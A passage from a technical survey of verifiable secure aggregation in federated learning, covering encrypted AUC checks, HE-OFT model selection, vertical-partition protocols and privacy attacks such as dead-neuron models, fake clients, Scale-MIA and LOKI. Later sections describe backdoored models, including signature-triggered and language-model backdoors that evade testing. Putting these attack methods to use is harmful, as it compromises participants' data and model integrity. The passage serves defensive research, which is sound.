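The factors turn the two results into $r_0 \cdot \mathrm{num} + r_1 \cdot \mathrm{denom}$ and $r_2 \cdot \mathrm{denom}$. If $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 6, 5 and 7 in one run, an honest aggregator returns 230 and 112 (leaving aside $c$ and $d$). The clients compute $(230/112 - 5/7) \times 7/6 = 1.5625$ and halve it to get an AUC of 0.78. If the factors are 4, 3 and 5 in the other run, the aggregator returns 148 and 80, which give the same AUC.

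The check needs the term with $r_1$. Without it, an aggregator could multiply the first result by 1.1 in both runs, and the clients would get 0.86 twice and accept. With it, they get 0.901 in one run and 0.897 in the other. CKKS results are approximate, so in practice the clients have to tolerate a tiny difference between the runs, and a very small forgery could go undetected.

The cancelling values make omissions detectable. At the threshold 0.5, hospital 1 might send $1 + 6 = 7$ and hospital 2 $4 - 6 = -2$, which still add up to 5. If the aggregator leaves out hospital 2, it gets 7 instead of 1, and a different wrong number in the other run. The same happens if a hospital drops out on its own, so the clients would have to start again without it.

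The clients can protect individual thresholds by splitting them into pieces. For the entries 7 and 1, they could split 7 into 3 and 4 and pair each piece with 1, since $3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1$ is still 7. They then shuffle all the pieces, in a different order for each run. To change one threshold consistently, the aggregator has to find that threshold's pieces in both runs. With 100 thresholds, the estimated chance of guessing them is 1 in $2^{60}$ for four pieces per threshold and 1 in $2^{107}$ for seven.

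In tests on an advertising dataset, FHAUC needed 0.68 seconds on one processor core to compute the AUC for 100 parties, and the result was within 0.07% of the true value. The protected variant, timed with four pieces, took almost twice as long. The size of the test set does not affect these times, because clients send only counts.

DPAUC, an earlier method, has clients add random noise to their counts instead of encrypting them. With 100 test cases, 100 thresholds and the strongest privacy setting in the comparison, its average AUC was 192, although no AUC can exceed 1. With 458,407 cases, the average was 0.749, close to the true 0.745. DPAUC also lets the aggregator estimate how many cases each client has. At that privacy setting, the estimate is typically within about 110 cases of the true number, however large the client is.

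In FHAUC, every client knows the decryption key and all the random values, so one client that helps a malicious aggregator can expose the counts and forge the AUC. The estimates of $2^{60}$ and $2^{107}$ apply only to an aggregator that guesses. Like FHAUC, VERITAS hid its test values in secret positions, and attacks on it found those positions by computing on encrypted data. FHAUC's security argument doesn't rule out a similar attack, though a modulus with room for only one multiplication would make it much harder.

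Clients also run the check after decryption, so an aggregator that notices a rejection may learn something about the key, as described earlier. The rotation keys that FHAUC needs to add up entries within a ciphertext give the aggregator more ways to do this. Using a new key for each evaluation would be a simple precaution.

### HE-OFT: many counts, one decrypted value

Sometimes the clients want only a decision. For example, HE-OFT, Kanpak and colleagues' system for jointly fine-tuning a classifier, must choose between two ways of answering queries without revealing how well either works for any client.

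Each client starts from the same public pretrained model and trains two small additions to it. An adapter changes how the model represents its input, and a head turns that representation into one score per class. The server merges the encrypted heads into a shared head that nobody decrypts, while the adapters stay with the clients. The clients can use the shared head with the unmodified public model or with their own adapters. Using the unmodified model was more accurate for sorting news into four topics (65% compared with 48%), while using the adapters was more accurate for sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (69% compared with 21%).

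Letting clients vote between their adapters and the plain model, based on tests on data they kept out of training, works badly because each client has examples of only some classes. Suppose there are four equally common classes and each client has examples of two. A client's adapter might get 90% right on those two and almost nothing right on the others, while the plain model gets 60% right on all four. Every client would vote for its adapter, even though the plain model is more accurate overall.

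HE-OFT instead estimates the accuracy over all the clients' classes:

$$E = \sum_c p_c a_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in everyone's data and $a_c$ is the accuracy on that class. For the adapters, accuracy counts as zero on any class the client doesn't have. In the example, the adapter scores 45% and the plain model 60%.

The server computes both estimates under encryption. For every held-out example, each client sends the label as an encrypted vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The server multiplies the encrypted scores by this vector to pick out the score of the correct class. It compares that score with the highest score and, if they are equal, adds 1 to an encrypted count for that class. It then weights the counts by the encrypted class shares, compares the two estimates and blanks everything except the answer. The clients jointly decrypt a single value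 that shows which option won.

Kanpak and colleagues compared selection rules in 27 test settings:

| Rule | Correct choices | Average accuracy lost by a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clients vote | 8 of 27 | 7.4 points |
| Always use the plain model | 19 of 27 | 19.8 points |
| HE-OFT's estimate | 23 of 27 | 2.1 points |

Encrypted comparisons make the selection slow. It took 400 seconds and 3.4 GiB of traffic with five clients and four classes, and about two hours and 145 GiB with 20 clients and 100 classes. The clients have to do the selection only once.

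The finished classifier reached 61% to 79% accuracy on five tasks, compared with 20% to 48% for a client training alone. It kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a model visible to all clients. A query takes between 7 and 29 minutes on one core, nearly all of it spent finding the highest score under encryption. With four classes, a query that returned the scores themselves would take 2.6 seconds, but a client could then work out the whole head from 769 well-chosen queries.

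HE-OFT's privacy guarantee assumes the server follows the protocol, and nothing verifies the selected index. A server that swapped the two options would lower the bank-message classifier's accuracy by 48 points, and the choice would look ordinary to the clients.

Kanpak and colleagues point out that the query calculation is deterministic, so someone with the encrypted head and the encrypted query could repeat it and check that the resulting ciphertexts match bit for bit. The checker would have to do this for every query. With four classes, the whole head fits into one ciphertext, so a malicious server could steal it with one unchecked decryption request.

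### Partial scores from data split by feature

In the systems described so far, each client holds data about different people. A bank and a shop may instead hold different information about the same people. To train a joint model that predicts who will repay a loan, they have to combine two partial scores for each customer.

*Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) describes how to combine encrypted scores and predictions for logistic regression, using Paillier encryption. A coordinator holds the decryption key and matches the two companies' customers by comparing coded versions of names and birth dates. It then gives both companies an encrypted 1 or 0 for each row, which cancels rows without a match. Neither company learns which customers they share.

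The bank knows whether each customer repaid, written as $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. A customer's score is the sum of the bank's part, $\theta_A \cdot x_A$, and the shop's part, $\theta_B \cdot x_B$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x$ for the customer's data. Training needs the residual, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Its exact formula isn't linear, so Hardy and colleagues replace it with the approximation

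$$\tfrac14(\theta_A \cdot x_A + \theta_B \cdot x_B) - \tfrac12 y$$

Suppose the bank's part of this expression, including $y$, is −0.2 for one customer and 0.6 for another. The bank encrypts both numbers and sends them to the shop, which adds its own parts, 0.1 and 0.05, to get encrypted residuals of −0.1 and 0.65. If the customers made 4 and 2 purchases, the shop multiplies each residual by that customer's purchases and adds the results: $-0.1 \times 4 + 0.65 \times 2 = 0.9$. Dividing by the number of customers, 2, gives the encrypted gradient for the shop's parameter. The bank does the same for its own data, and the coordinator decrypts the gradients and updates the model.

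Hardy and colleagues report that the model is as accurate as one trained on pooled data, and that the system handles millions of customers with hundreds of features. They assume that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes.

### When a participant controls the coordinator

In *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) doubt the assumption that nobody colludes, because in practice one of the participants usually runs the coordinator. In their attack, the bank has the coordinator's key but otherwise follows the protocol. It decrypts the shop's partial scores, which it already receives in every round, and gets the changes in the shop's parameters from the coordinator.

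The bank can then recover the shop's features by solving linear equations. Suppose the shop has two features for a customer. In one round its parameters change by (0.2, 0.1) and the customer's partial score rises by 1.1. In another they change by (0.1, 0.3) and the score rises by 1.3. The only feature values that fit both equations are 4 and 3. The bank needs as many independent equations as the shop has features, and it gets one from each pass through the training data.

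Weng and colleagues tested the attack on FATE's logistic regression. After 100 passes with batches of fewer than 500 records, the equations were enough to recover all of the other party's data in two datasets, one of 30,000 credit records and one of vehicle shapes. The attack failed on a set of 699 breast cancer records, probably because it had many features and few records.

*Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each company adds a random number to its encrypted gradient and subtracts it after decryption. This hides the gradients from the coordinator, but the coordinator can still use its key to decrypt the partial scores.

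### Protocols without a coordinator

The simplest way to remove the coordinator is to give the decryption key to the bank, which holds the labels. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, this reduces the exchanges per round from six to four. The shop still masks its gradient, but the bank now decrypts the shop's partial score for every customer as a normal part of training, which gives it half of what the attack needed.

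SecureBoost builds decision trees from data split by feature. It also has no coordinator, and Weng and colleagues attacked it too. The bank sends an encrypted gradient for each customer. The shop groups its customers into bins, for example by spending, and returns the encrypted sum of the gradients in each bin.

Paillier plaintexts are so long that the bank can put a marker in the unused digits of each gradient, which the shop can't see because the gradients are encrypted. If three customers have the markers 001, 010 and 100 and a bin's sum ends in 101, the bin contains the first and third customers. In the tests, the bank recovered the shop's grouping of the marked customers with 100% accuracy while training a single tree.

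Huang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *EFMVFL*, give neither company the other's scores. The companies split their partial scores and the labels into random shares, and from these each computes a share of the residuals. For the residuals −0.1 and 0.65, the bank might hold −0.4 and 0.4, and the shop 0.3 and 0.25. The shop then gets its gradient as follows:

1. It multiplies its own shares by the purchases: $4 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.7$.
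2. The bank sends its shares encrypted under its own key, and the shop does the same calculation on the ciphertexts, which gives an encryption of $-0.8$.
3. The shop subtracts a random number, say 5, and the bank decrypts −5.8 and sends it back.
4. The shop adds 5 again and gets $1.7 - 0.8 = 0.9$, as before.

On a set of 30,000 credit card customers, training took 23 seconds and used 26 MB of traffic, compared with 35 seconds and 14 MB for a design with a coordinator. The models were equally good. A design that used only secret sharing took 71 seconds and 182 MB. Huang and colleagues used 1,024-bit Paillier keys, half the length that PriVeriFL treats as the minimum, so a secure deployment would be slower. With more than two companies, two of them hold the shares in each round and could reconstruct everyone's partial scores if they colluded. The proposed remedy, picking a different pair at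 random each time, limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The security proof assumes that both companies follow the protocol. If the bank returned −4.8 instead of −5.8, the shop would get a gradient of 1.9 instead of 0.9 and notice at most that the model fits badly. With Paillier, checking the decryption takes little computation. The bank, as key holder, can recover the random factor in the ciphertext and reveal it, so the shop could encrypt −5.8 with that factor and compare the result with the original ciphertext. This would prove that the bank decrypted correctly, but not that its shares of the residuals were correct.

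## What does a correctly computed sum leave unprotected?

Even if the hashes match, the signatures are valid and every client accepts the total, the aggregator may have chosen whose data to include, or arranged the round so that the total exposes one client's data. The total is also wrong if a client encrypted a false number, even if the aggregator added everything correctly.

### Why an omission looks like a dropout

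A server can leave out a client's input and still prove that it added the rest correctly. Suppose that, of the three clients with scores 4, 7 and 9, the second loses its connection, and an honest server returns 13 with valid evidence that it added 4 and 9. If the second client had sent its ciphertext and the server had deleted it, the server could have returned the same total with the same evidence. If clients communicate only through the server, the first and third clients receive the same messages in both cases, so they can't tell them apart. Any rule that accepts the honest total also accepts the dishonest one, and a rule that rejects both stops the training whenever a client loses its connection.

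For this reason, Zhu, Gong and colleagues weaken FOVA's guarantee when clients may drop out. Clients can then know only that the total is correct for some set of participants. Better hashes or proofs wouldn't change this, because nothing the other clients receive reveals the deleted ciphertext. A remedy can either cap the number of clients the server may drop or let a dropped client, which knows it sent a ciphertext, report the omission.

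Requiring a minimum number of participants sets such a cap. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, the server stops unless at least $(1-\delta)n$ of the $n$ clients answer in time at each stage. A malicious server would skip this check, so the clients have to count the signed acknowledgements it forwards. With ten hospitals and $\delta = 0.1$, nine are enough, so the company in the earlier example can still leave out the hospital with the difficult cases. For a one-off evaluation, it seems better to require all ten and repeat the round if one is offline.

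Signed participant lists let a hospital see that its name is missing, but the server can claim that the hospital's message came late. A public log that clients write to directly makes this claim harder to defend. In the model that Rizzini and colleagues describe, a log entry may contain only a hash that points to the ciphertext. The server can then still claim that the ciphertext never arrived, and a malicious client could post a hash and withhold the ciphertext to make the server look dishonest. Posting the whole ciphertext resolves such disputes. This is impractical for an 86 MB model update but practical for an encrypted count table, which takes about 22 KB with the small BFV parameters worked out earlier. Clients that post whole ciphertexts must not share one decryption key, since any of them could then read the others' entries.

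When the participants are phones, the server usually also chooses which ones to invite. *Lotto* (2024) instead has phones select themselves with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random and comes with a proof that the phone computed it correctly. A phone joins if its output for the current round number falls below a public threshold, and the other participants check its proof. Each round needs a new number, or the server could reuse a selection that suited it. The server might still ignore a phone that selected itself, so *Lotto* needs a separate safeguard against this.

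Signatures help only if the server doesn't control the signers. Takagi and Hasegawa have an enclave wait for signatures from auditor clients before aggregating, but they acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the server picks auditors it controls.

### A hidden trigger as a receipt

Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, let a client find out from the model itself whether the server included its update:

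1. Before training, each client secretly chooses a small patch, such as a red square, and a false label, such as "bird". It also gets a secret number that tells it in which rounds it is the verifier. Each round has exactly one verifier, and the server doesn't know which client it is.
2. The verifier trains normally, then trains on some of its own pictures with the patch and the false label. It amplifies this second change so that it survives averaging and adds it to its update.
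3. When the new model arrives, the verifier tests it on the patched pictures. If the model rarely answers "bird", the verifier rejects the round and tells the others.

Later training quickly erases the trigger, because neural networks forget what they stop practising. The clients also finish with some training on clean data.

In tests with image classifiers, the method had a 99.99% probability of detecting omissions over 100 affected rounds. For one common network, it was more than 1,000 times as fast as the cryptographic schemes it was compared with. But a server that leaves out one of ten clients in a single round gets caught only if that client is the verifier, a chance of 10%. If it does this in 100 randomly chosen rounds, its chance of escaping is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. So the method deters a server that cheats throughout training much more than one that cheats once, in the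 last round. It also can't protect a table of counts, and a small change to a few parameters would probably leave the trigger working.

### Sending clients different models

A client's update depends on the model it starts from, and the server usually supplies that model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can extract one client's update from a correct sum by sending clients different models.

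Their first attack uses ReLU neurons, which output 0 unless their weighted input plus bias is positive. If the server sets a neuron's weights and bias to 0, the neuron outputs 0 for every input, and its gradient is also 0. The server sends a model made of these dead neurons to everyone except the target, who gets the real model. Suppose three clients would normally send 4, 7 and 9, and the second is the target. The other two now send 0, so the total is the target's 7. Adding more clients doesn't protect the target, because they would also send 0.

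Clients with the dead model could easily notice that their gradients are zero. The second attack is harder to spot because it disables only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the network in the experiments. The server trains the target's copy so that these two parameters get a gradient only if a particular picture is in the target's batch. It then checks whether the total is zero at those two positions.

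Pasquini and colleagues tested this second attack on three image collections. It was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% of the time in the worst setting. It never missed an image that was in the batch, and its false alarms came from images that the network treated as similar.

Clients can prevent both attacks by checking that they all received the same model. They can sign a hash of it and exchange the signatures, which may take an extra round of messages. Alternatively, each client can derive the mask it shares with another client from their shared secret and the model it received, so that the masks cancel only if both have the same model. In the earlier masking example, the clients held 5, 7 and 9 and sent 58, −5 and −32, which add up to the true total, 21. If the second client has a different model, its masks might be 71 and 90 instead of 40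 and 28. It then sends $7 - 71 + 90 = 26$, and the server gets $58 + 26 - 32 = 52$, from which it learns nothing. The separate-key lattice scheme could probably do the same if each client derived the random number $a$ from a hash of its model.

*Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol without pairwise masks, has clients send hashes of their models to the parties that help decrypt, which exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's. If the server has sent the dead model to everyone but the target, these parties exclude the target, so its update stays secret. *NOMAI* (2026) does a similar check when the model itself is secret. Its committees test whether a random combination of the differences between their copies is zero.

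None of these checks suits asynchronous training, in which clients deliberately start from different versions. Pasquini and colleagues leave that case open.

They also point out that verifying a sum of gradients is pointless if the server alone turns the sum into the next model. Clients that apply the verified total themselves need a model from the server only when training starts or a new client joins. This seems the simplest protection for a small group of hospitals, since they already have the total and only need to add it to their model.

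### Surrounding a client with fake ones

The server can also send everyone the same model and fill the round with clients of its own. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server picks one real user and has its fake clients contribute zeros, so the sum is again the target's update. The server also sets the model's weights so that many neurons respond to only one example each, which allows the division described at the start of the report.

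In this attack, each real client adds only a share of the random noise to its update, because the combined noise is supposed to protect everyone. With 100 participants, one client's noise is about a tenth as large as the total, and the fake clients add none. The server can also recover the same example from several neurons and average the copies, which removes some of the remaining noise.

In a simulation with 50 participants, each with 20 examples, the attack became less effective as more of the participants were real:

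| Real clients, including the target | Share of the target's examples the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 95% for the first case.) Fake clients are a realistic threat. Boenisch and colleagues cite a Google research project that added 189 devices it controlled to the training of Google's keyboard.

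Random selection would help, as long as the server can't influence it. If 10% of the enrolled phones were fake and the target's 49 companions were chosen at random, the chance that all 49 were fake would be about $10^{-49}$. Hospitals can instead agree on a list of members. For phone users who can't rely on either, Boenisch and colleagues recommend that they add enough noise to protect themselves, which makes the model less accurate, or take part only if they trust the server.

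*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) protects against fake clients and dead models by releasing an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed to it. However, the server and the parties that help decrypt learn which entries of each client's update are nonzero.

Subtracting two correct sums can also expose the update of a client that is in only one of them, as in the earlier examples. *Armadillo* reports that a server can learn about clients from the sums of many training rounds, and that So and colleagues proposed dividing the clients into groups to prevent this.

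### Reconstructing data from the total

Even when all clients are real and have the same model, the server may be able to recover their training data from the sum. FOVA hides the sum from the server for this reason, citing an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. That attack is probably *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

Shi and colleagues' attack targets image classifiers in which an encoder summarises each picture as a list of numbers and fully connected layers use that list to classify the picture. The server first trains an encoder together with a decoder that turns summaries back into pictures, using images similar to the clients'. It then puts the encoder into the shared model and sets the next layer's weights so that every neuron computes the average of the numbers in the summary, which they call its brightness. Each neuron activates only when the brightness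 exceeds that neuron's own cutoff.

Suppose three pictures have the brightness values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three neurons have the cutoffs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron fires on all three pictures and the second on the last two. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves only the first picture's contribution. Dividing the weight part of this difference by the bias part gives the picture's summary, which the decoder turns into an image. The attack fails for pictures whose brightness values fall between the same two cutoffs, because their summaries blend.

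In tests with eight clients and CIFAR-10 pictures, the server recovered 93% of 64 pictures, 85% of 256 and 48% of 1,024. Reconstructing a batch of 256 took 0.22 seconds. Letting clients take five local steps lowered recovery rates only slightly. Noise added for differential privacy, a standard that limits what an output reveals about any one record, also made little difference, and the server still recovered 93% of 64 pictures at one privacy setting. The trained model's accuracy didn't fall.

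The attack requires two consecutive fully connected layers, which some modern networks lack. The server also needs suitable images of its own, although 500 were enough in one test. When the server prepared with pictures of butterflies and the clients had pictures of frogs, it recovered 47% of 256 client images, compared with 79% when the clients had a different kind of butterfly. The attack also doesn't reveal which client an image came from.

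In *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the server can tell which client a recovered picture came from, because it gives each client a different set of image filters that keeps the clients' gradients separate in the sum. In a single round with 100 clients holding 64 pictures each, the attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 pictures. Unlike Scale-MIA, LOKI changes the model's architecture, which clients could notice.

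The defences discussed so far therefore stop different attacks:

| Attack | Clients check that they got the same model | Clients compute every model themselves | Server never sees the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless a client helps |
| Fake clients | No effect | Still exposes the target's update | No effect, because a fake client gets the sum |
| Scale-MIA | No effect | Stops it | Stops it unless a client helps |
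| LOKI | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless a client helps |

Clients need to compute the first model as well as the later ones. Shi and colleagues suggest attacking in the first round, when the starting weights can look arbitrary. Clients can prevent this by generating those weights from joint random seeds, as in Zhou's scheme.

### False inputs that add up correctly

A hospital that found 60 of its 100 tumours can encrypt 90 found and 10 missed, and the verified total will include those false numbers. A client can also submit a training update that spoils the model or plants a backdoor. A server that receives unencrypted updates might detect an odd one, but encryption hides the individual updates.

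False updates can also threaten other clients' privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a client that manipulates its own gradients to reconstruct other clients' data. Hiding the sum from the server doesn't help against this client, and some standard defences may increase the leak.

Zero-knowledge proofs let clients show that hidden values stay within limits. Besides the range proofs described earlier, clients can use a norm proof, which limits the length of the whole update, usually through the sum of its squared entries. Without range proofs, a norm proof can fail because the sum can wrap around the modulus. For example, modulo 101, the vector (10, 1) has squared length $100 + 1 = 101 \equiv 0$, so a client could pass it off as a vector of length zero.

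Norm limits matter because averaging dilutes each client's update. Among 100 clients, an attacker may have to multiply its update by up to 100 to take over the model in one round, and the limit blocks this. *Armadillo* cites an experiment in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped such boosted attacks. Attackers can still evade the limit, for example by spreading a backdoor over many rounds or several colluding clients. The limit may also conflict with the receipt method by Qin and colleagues, in which an honest verifier amplifies part of its update.

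ACORN combines such proofs with secure aggregation on one server. Clients must prove something about every entry, so their work grows with the model's size. Mario, the multi-server protocol with range proofs, was several times as fast. For a table of four counts, the proofs would take very little work. They could show that no count is negative and that the counts add up to 100 tumours. This would expose a hospital that claims to have found 900 tumours, but not one that falsely claims 90.

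*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) tries to judge whether an update is useful as well as whether it is small. Its server has a small, clean dataset to help detect malicious updates. An earlier rule, FLTrust, trains a reference update on such data, then gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction and none to those whose updates point the opposite way. Cai and colleagues designed their own rule because they considered existing ones either open to attackers who adapt to them or too complex to prove quickly.

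Clients in VFEFL encrypt their updates with functional encryption and prove that their ciphertexts and key shares follow the protocol, so a client can't ruin decryption with a wrong key share. The scheme aims to defend against random updates, deliberately wrong labels and attacks that adapt to the filter. It needs no second server, but its elliptic-curve pairings and other group arithmetic take much more computation than adding lattice ciphertexts. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol. A malicious server could choose reference data that resembles a favoured client's.

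*SLVR* (2025) uses the clients' own validation data instead. Several parties jointly test each hidden update on these data and multiply it by 1 if it passes and by 0 if it fails, without learning the result. PRoVEFL, described in the previous section, also filters hidden updates across several servers. All of these methods may mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. For example, a filter could reject the hospital with the difficult cases because its update differs from the others.

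Proving that a client trained correctly on real data would be more direct. Rizzini and colleagues find that proofs about the data seem feasible, but few systems use them. They also find that proofs of training still take a lot of computation and rarely scale to modern models. Even a perfect proof of training couldn't show that a doctor labelled the scans correctly.

### What testing the model can find

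Clients can test the model they receive on their own cases, which should expose crude sabotage, but a good backdoor is much harder to detect. The backdoor by Sun and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point when the server refreshed it regularly. A hospital that tests a model of about 90% accuracy on 1,000 images can measure its accuracy only to within about one percentage point, so it couldn't notice the drop.

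Clients can also compare the size of the model's latest change with the sizes of its changes in earlier rounds. Zhu, Dai and colleagues tested this check on the first and last layers of the language models they had backdoored. It can catch large edits, but a server that knows about the check can keep its edit small or disguise it.

Testing cannot rule out every backdoor. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels in a small colour picture can have $256^{12}$ different colourings, far too many to try. Crude backdoors often react to patches similar to the trigger, so a tester may find them, but an attacker can avoid this by using a digital signature as the trigger. The model then behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging the signature, which fits the theoretical result mentioned earlier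 that no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

A client that computes the final model from a verified total can rule out a backdoor that the aggregator inserted after the addition, such as the clinic advertisement in the attack by Zhu, Dai and colleagues, but not one that another client trained into its update. Training the model further on its own clean data may weaken that second kind of backdoor, as it erases the triggers that Qin and colleagues use, but attackers design their backdoors to survive further training.
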